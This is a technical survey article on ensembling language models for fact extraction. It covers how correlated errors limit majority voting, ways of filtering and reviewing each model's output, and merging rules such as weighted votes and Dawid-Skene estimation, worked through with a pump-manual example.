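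The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. In a simulation where models with the same error rates voted independently and some pairs were harder than others, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer. If the models were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one pair. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% for independent models.

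Kohli's reference answers are the majority views of 100 people, and he deliberately included pairs on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Models' errors are also correlated when they answer from memory. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., October 2026) reports the answers of 15 models to 305 multiple-choice questions, given without documents or internet access. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions (the oracle score). Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting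 doesn't help, and they attribute the gap between the vote and the oracle score to correlated errors.

The first conclusion is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and it beat their average accuracy of 74.6% by almost 10 points. Someone who didn't know which model was best would probably have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

The oracle score is also a poor measure of the panel's knowledge. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A better comparison is with 15 independent voters averaging 74.6% accuracy, whose majority would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was about 14 points less accurate. Voting still helped, but the models' overlapping errors removed much of the gain that independent voters would have produced.

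*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, November 2026) measures the kinds of error separately. The study collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that asked for rough estimates of quantities. It measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer of 800 when the truth is 8,000 is off by one. Across the questions, errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from two different models. If the models are about equally noisy, about 59% of the variation in error is shared bias, 32% is each model's own bias, and 9% is run noise.

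By the formula for n_eff, thirty runs of one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent runs, and thirty different models would be equivalent to 1.65. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged thirty runs, the typical error fell by 1.7%. It would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the runs had been both independent and unbiased on each question. A few questions have extremely large or small answers, which inflates the correlation between models. Without those questions, the correlation between two models' average errors drops from 0.83 to about 0.65, which is still high. All the models were fairly small and ran with their reasoning modes off, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current models.

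In the same study, models revised their answers after seeing their teammates' answers. After two rounds of revision, the spread of answers within teams of five had fallen by 93%, but individual models' average error per question had hardly changed. On at least half of the questions, three or more members of a typical team now gave exactly the same number. If the engineer lets her models confer before they vote, they will agree much more, but their agreement will be very little evidence that they are right.

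Models share more errors in some subjects than in others. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had four models from different companies answer each question once, and recorded how often all four agreed and how often the agreed answer was correct.

| Question set | All four give the same wrong answer | Right when all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
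| GPQA (graduate science) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

Mathematical answers are mostly numbers or formulas, and wrong ones rarely match. The other two sets are multiple-choice, so wrong answers can easily coincide, but Liu also found misconceptions that the models shared. On some GPQA questions, for example, every model used the default textbook unit instead of the one the answer required. The same could easily happen in extraction, where a value with the wrong unit looks normal.

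### When voting helps anyway

Defenders of voting can accept nearly all of this and still prefer five models to one, because that preference doesn't depend on the near-certainty in Condorcet's theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are better than small ones but still fallible. Averaging also helps when models are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of five models has 40% less variance than a single model, which is well worth having if the extra runs are cheap.

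Some panels outperform their best member, but others don't. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product attribute labels in online shops, a task much like extraction. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth only 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel outperformed every single judge. Kohli's panel, worth about 2.2 independent judges, was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member but only level with its best one. On two other sets of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

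Using different models also tends to be better than repeating one. Liu compared a vote of four models with votes among up to 32 samples from a single model. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the four models reached 70.0%, while the single model reached 43.3% with all 32 samples. The difference is only eight problems, but four models also beat 32 samples on larger sets of olympiad and science questions. Several of the studies measured how correlated the errors were:

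| Study | Same model, repeated | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *SynthAVE* | – | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 0.59 (any two models) | 0.59 (any two models) |

Using several models instead of one makes a large difference where a study measured it, but drawing them from several families instead of one makes a smaller difference, and sometimes none. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Keeping only the best model from each family made the panel slightly less independent, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

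Changing the prompt does even less to make errors independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a failed attempt to make one model's errors in competition mathematics more varied by telling it to use a different strategy each time, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the options and raised the temperature, and the nine models were still worth only 2.15 to 2.18 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94.

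A more promising approach is to measure the models' errors and choose the panel accordingly. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would contain the most accurate models. Because errors are correlated, their method instead adds one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers provide the most information about the truth beyond the answers already collected. They tested it with 12 models on medical exam questions, which they had converted into yes-or-no form. The first two picks were GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI. The third was Qwen3-235B, which was less accurate than some of the remaining OpenAI models but made different mistakes.

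The resulting panel of five was wrong on 16.3% of the test questions, compared with 17.0% for panels of the most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on about 17%, so adding four carefully selected models reduced the error by less than one percentage point. A method that mainly avoided models with similar answers did no better. Its second pick was LLaMA-3.1-8b, which was 66% accurate, and its error levelled off at around 17.3%. The successful method also needs questions with known answers from the same field. Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of theirs to estimate how the models' errors were related, and few people who want to extract facts from manuals will have such a set.

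Voting helps mainly when the right answer gets more votes than any single wrong answer on most items. This is more likely for numerical questions with many possible wrong values than for yes-or-no questions, and more likely for well-covered topics than for obscure ones. The models also need to answer without access to each other's output.

The models should also be similarly accurate. Liu concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest model when accuracy varies widely, as it did in the Colombian study, where it ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Giving the better models more weight barely helped in Kohli's tests. An uneven mix of model families can also skew the vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers models that interpret images, points out that a large family of very similar models casts one vote per member but contributes only about one independent vote, so four versions of one model can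 outvote three unrelated ones.

Even when models are similarly accurate, a panel of them may not beat its best member. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of about equal accuracy, the mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than the average for single-model teams, but not clearly lower than that of the best single-model team. They tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. An engineer with a few hundred checked items can find out which model is best for her manuals and may not need a vote. Without those items, she can't tell which model to trust, so a vote at least protects her from choosing a bad one.

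### When every model reads the same source

Models can also make the same mistake because the text they read is wrong. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) compares two kinds of jury. If each juror has independent evidence, Condorcet's theorem applies, and a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. If all the jurors review the same evidence, adding jurors only brings the majority closer to the best possible reading of it, so the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. For example, if 5% of manuals misprint the pump's seal interval, a thousand perfect readers of the same manual will still get the interval wrong 5% of the time.

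A false source that every model reads therefore produces a shared error, whether it contains a printing mistake or someone deliberately planted a wrong interval where models will find it. Models that read accurately will reproduce the error more reliably than those that don't, so the vote may well be unanimous. In extraction from documents, the item counts as correct because the source supports it. Voting over models can check how well they read the manual, but not whether the manual is right. For that, the engineer needs separate sources, such as the seal maker's data sheet and the workshop's own repair records, and she should count one vote per source instead of one per model. Three models reading one manual count as one source, as do ten web pages that repeat the same forum post. A single model can provide three sources if it reads three documents that didn't copy from each other. Counting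 sources is much harder with elicitation from memory, because an answer doesn't come with a record of the pages behind it, and three models that agree may all have learned the number from the same page.

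## Cleaning each model's output before merging

Suppose three models read a pump manual and each returns a list of maintenance intervals. One list has an interval without a unit, another includes the shaft seal twice under different names, and the third stops in the middle of a row. Counting votes on these lists would give the wrong totals, so purification repairs or removes such items first.

*Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Jin, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowledge purification" in a different sense, to mean condensing several models' explanations of the same answer into one. Unlike filtering, which shortens each model's list before a vote, this produces a single text, so there is nothing left to vote on.

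### Checking the format

The simplest filters should come first, because an ordinary program can run them and a reviewer can't judge an unreadable item. A format check tests whether a program can read the reply and whether each item has all its parts. *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction* (Pan, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict format to extract configuration steps from manuals for Huawei's network switches. Each step has fields for its number, text, goal and notes, and the model must return an empty list for anything the manual doesn't give. A program can then distinguish a step that has no goal from a reply with a missing field.

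Deleting everything that fails the check can remove true items, such as "coupling: 1,000" with the unit missing. The loss is larger when one error makes the whole reply unreadable. In eolas, the system for extracting materials data, a reply with a syntax error produces no graph, so every triple from that passage is lost. Repairing an item is better than deleting it if there is only one plausible fix. If every interval in the manual is in hours, a program can safely add the unit, but if some are in days, the unit would be a guess.

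A truncated or empty reply is a reason to retry, preferably with a shorter passage, because the same request may well fail again. But an empty reply can also be correct, since some chapters of the manual contain no maintenance intervals. Repeating the request until the model returns an interval would encourage it to invent one. The prompt should ask for an explicit answer, such as "NA", when there is nothing to extract.

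The eolas results show how easily a program can mistake unusable output for a correct empty answer. Sbodio and colleagues tested their system on 111 passages, 14 of them irrelevant, so a system that never returned anything would be right on 12.6%. They counted a graph as a success if correcting it would take at most a threshold fraction, such as a fifth, of the effort of deleting it and building the right one from scratch. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 12.6% at every threshold when it had to write triples in the Turtle format without worked examples. When it used a simpler format that a program then converted into triples, it succeeded on 25% to 34% of passages at the threshold of a fifth. Probably the model produced almost no usable Turtle, and the test counted its failures on the irrelevant passages as correct answers.

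### Why a failed reply is not a vote against

If a model reads the whole manual and returns no interval for the coupling, that is weak evidence that the manual doesn't give one. An unreadable reply is not evidence either way, so counting it as a vote against every item makes the voting rule stricter than intended.

Suppose three models independently return each true item 70% of the time and each false item 10% of the time, and the engineer keeps items with at least two votes.

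| Third reply | Votes needed | True items kept | False items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives intact | 2 of 3 | 78% | 3% |
| Fails and counts as a vote against | 2 of 2 | 49% | 1% |
| Fails, and the engineer lowers the threshold | 1 of 2 | 91% | 19% |

If the program treats the failure as a "no", the two-of-three rule keeps only items that appear in both remaining lists and loses more than a third of the true items it would have kept. Lowering the threshold keeps more true items but lets in over six times as many false ones. Neither is a good substitute for the third reply, so a retry is usually worthwhile. A truncated reply can still count for the chapters it covers, but the program should treat it as missing for the rest.

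### Checking the content

A well-formed item can still be false. If the prompt asks for a supporting quotation with each item, a program can search the manual for that quotation. Pan and colleagues require the model to copy text word for word, partly to reduce hallucinations. Eolas flags any value without an exact or near match in the passage. This catches the invented oil interval unless "2,000" appears elsewhere in the text.

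The quotation must also support the item. "Replace the shaft seal every 8,000 operating hours" is a real line from the manual, but it doesn't support "bearings: 8,000 h". A text search can't find this error, so a person or another model has to compare the item with the quotation. The search can also reject correct items, for example if the number is spelled out as "eight thousand" in the manual or if the item combines a number from a table with a heading two pages earlier. Sbodio and colleagues mention that a model may correctly infer a simulation method from the name of the software. Their benchmark counts this as an error because the method isn't stated in the text, but other users might want to keep it. These text searches aren't possible when models answer from memory.

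The next step is to apply constraints from the ontology and the units. A rule that intervals must be times would reject "filter: 250 °C", but it would accept either 4,000 or 8,000 hours for the seal. *GraphMERT* (2025), which covers medical knowledge graphs, checks whether a triple is valid separately from whether it is true. Its example is "β-receptor – part of – human", which is plausible as a fact but breaks the graph's rules, because the receptor should be part of a specific structure such as the cell's outer membrane.

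Such constraints delete true facts that the ontology's designers didn't foresee. Eolas drops every triple whose class or relation is missing from its ontology. Sbodio and colleagues' experts found that an early version couldn't represent everything they needed without ambiguity, and the team had to revise it. Many rejected triples that use the same unknown relation may mean that the ontology is too narrow. Units are easier to handle, since a program can convert days into hours before it applies the rule.

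Removing duplicates prevents one model from voting twice for the same item, but it can also merge different items. A record of a seal's interval and a record of a seal's material don't contradict each other, but they may describe different seals. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found errors in GPTKB, the large knowledge base elicited from a model's memory, that probably came from merging. The researchers sampled triples until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. Nine of these had dubious relations, which they attribute to the step that grouped similar relation names. One triple gave the "method" of the television series *Connections* as "tt0078588", its identifier in a film database.

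Filtering out off-topic material before extraction can save money. Eolas can skip sentences that contain few or no terms from its dictionaries, so the model never processes them. But this could lose a sentence such as "In dusty conditions, halve this figure", which changes an interval without naming a part. When a model decides what is on topic, its decisions may also vary from run to run. Such variation accounted for two of the 20 missing Babylon entities in Giordano and Razniewski's study.

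Small losses at each filter add up. If six filters each delete 3% of the true items that reach them, only 83% remain (0.97⁶) when voting starts.

### What consolidation achieved in eolas

After extraction, eolas runs a set of rules that Sbodio and colleagues call consolidation heuristics. Besides flagging unsupported values and dropping triples outside the ontology, it uses approximate text matching to give the same entity the same identifier throughout the graph. It then applies four rules to the nodes:

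1. If two nodes have identical properties and values, merge them.
2. If two nodes belong to the same class and one contains only part of the other's information, delete the smaller one.
3. If two nodes of the same class have different but compatible information, merge them.
4. If a node is unconnected, link it to the graph if the ontology allows only one way to do so.

The rules mostly helped, but not by much. In the setup with the most successes at a strict threshold of a tenth, they raised Llama 3's score from 40.5% to 45.9%. They had the largest effect on Llama 4 without worked examples, raising its score from 11.7% to 32.4% at the threshold of a fifth. Across groups of setups, the improvement was statistically significant only without examples and at these two thresholds. Some setups got worse, but by at most two of the 111 passages. Sbodio and colleagues tested the rules only as a package,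 so their results don't show which ones helped. They say that the rules for hallucinations favour precision over recall. That suits a database whose users will trust each value, but it doesn't suit a search for everything known about a material.

### Review by a second model

The most expensive filter is a model that reviews another's output. Pan and colleagues use a reviewing model that compares the extracted steps with the manual and reports which entries are wrong, but can't delete any. If fewer than 90% are right, another model call rewrites the extraction prompt to address the errors, and the extraction runs again, up to three times. They use GPT-5 for every role.

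On 50 manuals, the original prompts produced average correctness scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on the three extraction tasks. When extracting each manual's outline of steps, only two manuals scored below 0.9, and both reached 1.00 with a revised prompt. Two of the researchers also checked all the output. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.90 to 0.96 between the two researchers and at least 0.72 between them and the reviewer.

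Rewriting the prompt makes particular sense when most items are right. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of false items and 5% of true ones. From a list of 1,000 items that is 98% correct, it would delete 16 false items and 49 true ones. If the list were 73% correct, it would delete 216 false items and about 37 true ones. The reviewer is harmful for the first list and very useful for the second, so the engineer should check a sample of the list before deciding whether to use one.

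An earlier paper, *LUK* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024), uses review when drawing knowledge from a model's memory. It generates explanations of system logs, the terse messages that computers and network devices record as they run. For example, one message reports that the number of sessions on a wireless access point has exceeded its limit. A language model in the role of "Director" lists the points that an explanation should cover, an "Executor" writes it, and an "Evaluator" checks whether it is complete, consistent and concise. If it isn't, the Executor revises it, for up to three rounds. The Evaluator is given one good explanation and three flawed ones, with reasons, to show it what to look for.

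They then trained a small model, BERT, on the explanations and measured its accuracy on tasks such as identifying which part of a device had produced a message. In four comparisons, removing the Evaluator lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points. Removing only the Evaluator's examples lowered it by about as much. The drop was larger than with no Evaluator in only one of the four comparisons, and by less than 0.2 points, although Ma and colleagues write that removing the examples was worse. Most of the revision happened after the first round of feedback, and they recommend stopping there to save money.

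All three roles use the same language model, so the Evaluator is likely to miss factual errors that the model tends to make. It is better suited to finding omissions, and incomplete explanations were the most common fault it reported. Accuracy on the later tasks shows that the explanations were useful for training, but it does not measure how many of their statements were true.

### Approval by unanimous vote

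*Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) used agreement between models as a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 multiple-choice questions with answers, in the style of India's Civil Services examination. Human experts judged 57 correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B then answered the questions without seeing each other's replies, and Naik approved an item only if all three agreed. A program converted replies such as "a", "(a)" and "Option A" to the same form, so that differences in format didn't count as disagreement.

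| Validation | Precision | 95% confidence interval | Correct items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | – | 57 of 57 |
| Two models agree | 93.9% | 83.5% to 97.9% | 46 of 57 |
| Three models agree | 95.6% | 85.2% to 98.8% | 43 of 57 |

The last column is calculated from the reported precision and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall). Naik's table of outcomes lists 19 correct items as rejected, but the totals add up only if the number is 14 and two of the table's labels are swapped.

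The first two validators were well worth using, since they removed 18 of the 21 wrong items and 11 correct ones. Adding the third removed one more wrong item and three more correct ones. The resulting difference in precision was not statistically significant, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Accepting items on which any two of the three agreed gave a precision of 86.9%. Claude also helped to check its own questions, so its approval is weaker evidence than that of a model that had no part in writing them.

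Naik used multiple-choice questions because models word longer answers too differently for a program to compare them. But someone has to write a question for each extracted item and supply plausible wrong options. Naik observed that models sometimes had to choose an answer when none of the options was right. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models and found that they tend to choose a famous wrong answer over an obscure right one. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois instead of the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. If the engineer's options include the interval for a much more common pump, several validators may pick it for the same reason.

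### Rare facts and wrong reviewers

A reviewing model may reject a true fact because it has never learned it. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models retain facts that appear rarely in their training data less reliably than common ones. Only one model in a panel is likely to know such a rare fact, so the reviewer and the later vote may both remove it.

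*CREATE* (2026), a test of how creatively models connect facts, documents such mistakes. It used gpt-oss-120b to judge whether triples were true and compared the verdicts with the researchers' own labels for 346 relations. The judge's errors commonly came from lacking knowledge of obscure entities or misunderstanding what a triple meant. In one case, it rejected a true link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann.

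*CoLoTa* (2025) tested models on questions about famous entities and similar questions about obscure ones. Models did worse on the obscure ones, and the gap was larger when they had to verify a claim, as a reviewer does. On the obscure ones, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were less accurate but answered almost as often, so a reviewer can't be relied on to abstain when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

Allowing three verdicts (supported, contradicted and unknown) and automatically deleting only contradicted items would be safer. Human auditors also need the "unknown" option. Of the 50 GPTKB triples that the auditors could not verify, nine had subjects that were non-existent, ambiguous or obscure, such as a British Army officer named John Stewart who died in 1811. Some of those triples could still be true. When extracting from documents, the engineer can also give the reviewing model the relevant passage,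 which should make it rely less on memory.

A reviewer that can rewrite items may also introduce errors. If it wrongly changes the coupling's interval from 1,000 to 1,500 hours, nothing in the corrected list will show the mistake. Keeping the original item and the reason for each change makes such errors traceable.

### Condensing several explanations into one

Jin and colleagues study purification in knowledge distillation, the training of a small "student" model on the output of larger "teacher" models. Their students learn to answer multiple-choice questions on common sense and biomedicine from the correct answers and the teachers' explanations. An existing method, TinyLLM, uses every teacher's explanation. The average accuracy of all three students peaked at two teachers, although Jin and colleagues had expected more teachers to help. The 248-million-parameter student scored 53.6% with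 one teacher, 55.3% with two, 53.1% with three and 52.8% with four.

They attribute the decline to conflicts between the explanations. This is plausible, but they added the teachers in a fixed order, so the effect of having more teachers is hard to separate from the effect of which ones they added. However, a weak last teacher can't be the reason that four did no better than two, because the fourth was the most accurate.

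Their five purification methods each give the student a single explanation. One method has GPT-4 write it from all four. The others choose one teacher's explanation and discard the rest. The simplest of these, Plackett-Luce ranking, looks at questions with known answers and gives more weight to those that resemble the new question:

probability of choosing teacher i = total weight of the questions on which i was best / total weight of all the questions

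The best teacher on a question is the one that answered correctly with the shortest explanation. The table shows the students' average accuracy with four teachers, and the column headings are the students' sizes in millions of parameters.

| Source of the explanation | 77 | 248 | 783 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct answers only) | 43.5% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| All four teachers (TinyLLM) | 42.4% | 52.8% | 62.5% |
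| GPT-4's combined version | 42.0% | 53.4% | 63.3% |
| Teacher chosen by Plackett-Luce ranking | 42.5% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Teacher predicted by a small classifier | 44.5% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| Teacher whose learned vector best matches the question | 45.7% | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| Teacher chosen by reinforcement learning | 44.6% | 56.7% | 67.6% |

Using all four explanations was worse than using none. Choosing one teacher raised the largest student's accuracy by up to 5 points over TinyLLM, while GPT-4's combined version made little difference. Averaged over tests with two, three and four teachers, the combined version was 0.3 to 0.7 points worse than TinyLLM. In a test with Llama 3.1 70B in place of GPT-4, combining the explanations and training the student took 6.7 GPU hours, compared with 1.8 for the vector-matching method and 2.6 for TinyLLM.

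These results measure how well a student answers questions, not whether the explanations are true. The ranking, classifier and vector-matching methods predict from the question alone which teacher will be reliable, so they can't detect when a usually reliable teacher has made something up. All four selection methods also need questions with known answers. An engineer with no checked items from her manuals could use only the combined version, which is the one that didn't help.

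## Rules for merging the outputs of several models

Cleaning leaves the engineer with three readable lists of maintenance intervals. To merge them, a program has to decide which items contain the same fact and then apply a rule for which items to keep.

### Matching items

The easiest way to match items is to put them all in the same form. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) strips commas, units and trailing punctuation from numerical answers before comparing them, so "8,000 hours." and "8000" count as the same answer. This works for school word problems, where the question fixes the unit. In a manual, stripping units would also match "30 days" with "30 hours", so the engineer's program should convert units instead of deleting them.

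Names are harder to match than numbers. A list of synonyms can link "mechanical seal" to "shaft seal", but only if it includes that pair. Embeddings can match many of the pairs it omits. *ReX-GG* (Magnifico and Barbu, 2026) merges names such as "a coffee", "coffee" and "nice cup of coffee" whenever the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. It does this within one model's output, to connect the nodes of a graph, but the same comparison works across outputs.

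The engineer could also ask a language model whether two items state the same fact. A model can use context that an embedding misses, such as the manual using two names for the same part in different chapters. But three lists of 200 items contain 120,000 pairs from different lists, so a method that needs less computation should select the likely matches first. The judging model can also make mistakes, and its answers may change from run to run.

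Suppose one model returns "grease the bearings every 500 hours", another returns "grease the bearings every 5,000 hours", and a third returns nothing about bearings. The two intervals are different items with one vote each, so a majority rule drops both. But if an embedding wrongly matches them because their wording is so similar, the merged item has two votes and passes, even though only one model returned whichever number the program keeps.

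A missed match, by contrast, can make the majority rule delete a correct interval that two models found. If the program doesn't recognize that "shaft seal: 8,000 h" and "change the mechanical seal after 8,000 hours" are the same item, each gets only one vote. A rule that keeps everything would list the seal twice, and a rule that requires all three models to agree would lose an item after a single missed match. It therefore makes sense to compare part names by meaning but require the numbers to be equal after unit conversion.

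### Four rules applied to one manual

Suppose the three models, A, B and C, return the following intervals, and the program has matched them correctly.

| Part | Manual | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft seal | 8,000 h | 8,000 h | 8,000 h | 8,000 h |
| Bearings | 500 h | 500 h | 5,000 h | 5,000 h |
| Coupling | 1,000 h | 1,500 h | 1,000 h | 1,000 h |
| Filter | 250 h | 250 h | 250 h | (blank) |
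| Oil | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) | 2,000 h |

The union keeps every distinct item, the majority rule keeps those with at least two votes, and the intersection keeps those with three votes. The weighted vote gives more weight to models that have been more accurate, and it counts a blank as a vote that the manual gives no interval.

| Rule | Items kept | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
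| Union | 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% |
| Majority | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Intersection | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| Weighted vote | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |

The union contains two intervals each for the bearings and the coupling, so it is more useful as a list of things to look up than as a maintenance schedule. The majority rule and the weighted vote score the same, but the majority rule gets the bearings wrong because B and C share an error, and the weighted vote gets the coupling wrong because it adopts A's answer.

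The weights come from the models' accuracies. If a model is right with probability p on yes-or-no questions, its weight is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose A had an accuracy of 0.9 in earlier checks, and B and C each had 0.6. The weights are then 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so A outvotes B and C combined, and the weighted result is A's list. If the models err independently, the chance that A is right while B and C are both wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 14.4%. The chance that A is wrong while B and C are both right is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 3.6%. So when A disagrees with both, A is right four times out of five. Over many yes-or-no questions, an unweighted majority would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for A alone. A model with an accuracy below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

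In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove that no rule using the same information is more accurate on average than the weighted vote, provided that the models err independently. If all the models are equally accurate, the best rule is a plain majority vote. They also prove that the weighted vote beats every individual model unless one model's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined, as A's is here.

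Their formula covers questions with more than two possible answers as well. With K options, each model's weight increases by ln(K − 1):

w = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(K − 1)

This can reverse the result. If an interval has ten plausible wrong values, K is 11 and the weights become 4.50, 2.71 and 2.71. B and C together have 5.42 and outvote A, because two models that err independently would seldom pick the same wrong value out of ten. With these accuracies, B and C outvote A whenever there are more than four plausible wrong values. The weighted vote would then return the same list as the majority vote, including 5,000 hours for the bearings.

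But wrong values aren't equally likely. If a smudge after "500" in the scanned manual looks like another zero, B and C could easily both read 5,000. For this item, the engineer would do better to treat their agreement as a single vote. The formula doesn't account for such shared errors, because it uses only each model's accuracy and the number of options.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

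Measuring a model's accuracy normally requires checked answers. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates it from the pattern of agreement instead. It treats the true answers as unknown and alternates between estimating them and estimating how reliable each source is:

1. Take a first guess at the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each model's labels with these guesses to estimate how often it gives each label when each answer is true.
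3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for language models. Step 3 uses

probability that item i has true label k ∝ π_k × Π_m θ_m(label that model m gave | k)

where π_k is the estimated share of items with label k, and θ_m(j | k) is the estimated chance that model m answers j when the truth is k. Step 2 calculates that chance by adding up the current probabilities of k over the items that model m labelled j, and dividing by the total over all items. Keeping separate rates for each label is useful in extraction, because a model may often miss true items but seldom invent false ones.

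Suppose A, B and C each judge whether 100 candidate items are in the manual. They all agree on 60. A disagrees with the other two on 6, B on 17 and C on 17. To simplify the arithmetic, assume half of the candidates are true and each model is equally accurate on true and false ones.

| Round | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right when it disagrees with both |
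|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from majority vote) | 94.0% | 83.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 94.2% | 80.5% | 49% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 79.9% | 53% |
| Final | 97.7% | 78.3% | 77% |

On the six items where B and C agree with each other but not with A, the method starts by choosing the majority answer and ends by choosing A's. It switches because B and C each agree with A on 77 items but with each other on only 66. If errors are independent, the best explanation is that A is right more often than B or C.

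If B and C share errors, the same reasoning goes badly wrong. Suppose all three agree on 60 items, A disagrees with the other two on 30, and B and C each disagree with the other two on 5. Suppose A is right on all 30, because B and C misread the same smudges in the same way. The method estimates the accuracy of B and C at 95% each and A's at 67%, and it gives a probability of more than 99% that A is wrong on each of the 30 items. A plain majority vote would make the same 30 mistakes, but it wouldn't attach a probability of 99% to them. The engineer could discover the problem by looking up a few of the 30 items in the manual.

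*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) warns that language models with shared training data violate the method's independence assumption, and cites a proof that correlated errors can change which label is best. The GLAD extension also estimates each item's difficulty, which explains why models tend to fail on the same items, but it still assumes that their errors are independent once the difficulty is known.

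The method is more accurate than a majority vote when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested both on 1,500 items labelled by 12 simulated annotators: five good, five mediocre and two that were wrong at least half the time. The method's advantage was 6 to 7 percentage points. Without the two worst annotators, it fell to between 3 and 3.5 points. It rose to about 9 to 11 points when annotators missed true cases more often than they accepted false ones, as is common in extraction. But language models, unlike simulated annotators, learn from the same web pages, so a panel of them would probably gain less.

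A set of checked items can make the estimates more reliable. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified comments in computer code, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. Some outside information like this is essential with only two models, because their single rate of agreement isn't enough to determine the accuracy of each.

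*A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* (Yao, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to open questions, where models word their answers differently. It uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, rather than a label, as a noisy measurement of whether the answer is true. Answers with related meanings have related measurements, so evidence for "8,000 hours" also supports "after 8,000 hours of operation". The method estimates the truth of each answer together with each model's reliability and calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Yao and colleagues report that, on three sets of questions, it identified true answers and abstained from false ones better than existing methods. Modelling related answers helps match different wordings, but it doesn't by itself reveal that two models learned the same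 false number.

### Using correlations and learning the rule

Ai and colleagues also use agreement between models in place of an answer key, estimating from many questions how each model's answers predict the others'. "Surprisingly popular" voting, an established rule based on such predictions, picks the option that gets more votes than predicted. For example, if the models' usual pattern of agreement predicts 2.6 votes for 5,000 hours and 0.4 for 500, but the actual result is two votes for 5,000 and one for 500, the rule picks 500.

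The rule can work well for human crowds, in which a minority may know something that the majority doesn't. Ai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, it gives the right answer a smaller average lead than a plain majority vote does. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule is meant to correct, which is hard to reconcile with the many shared errors that other studies have found. Their main proofs assume that models err independently given the true answer, which rules out shared misconceptions. Ai and colleagues also extend the results to a setting without this assumption.

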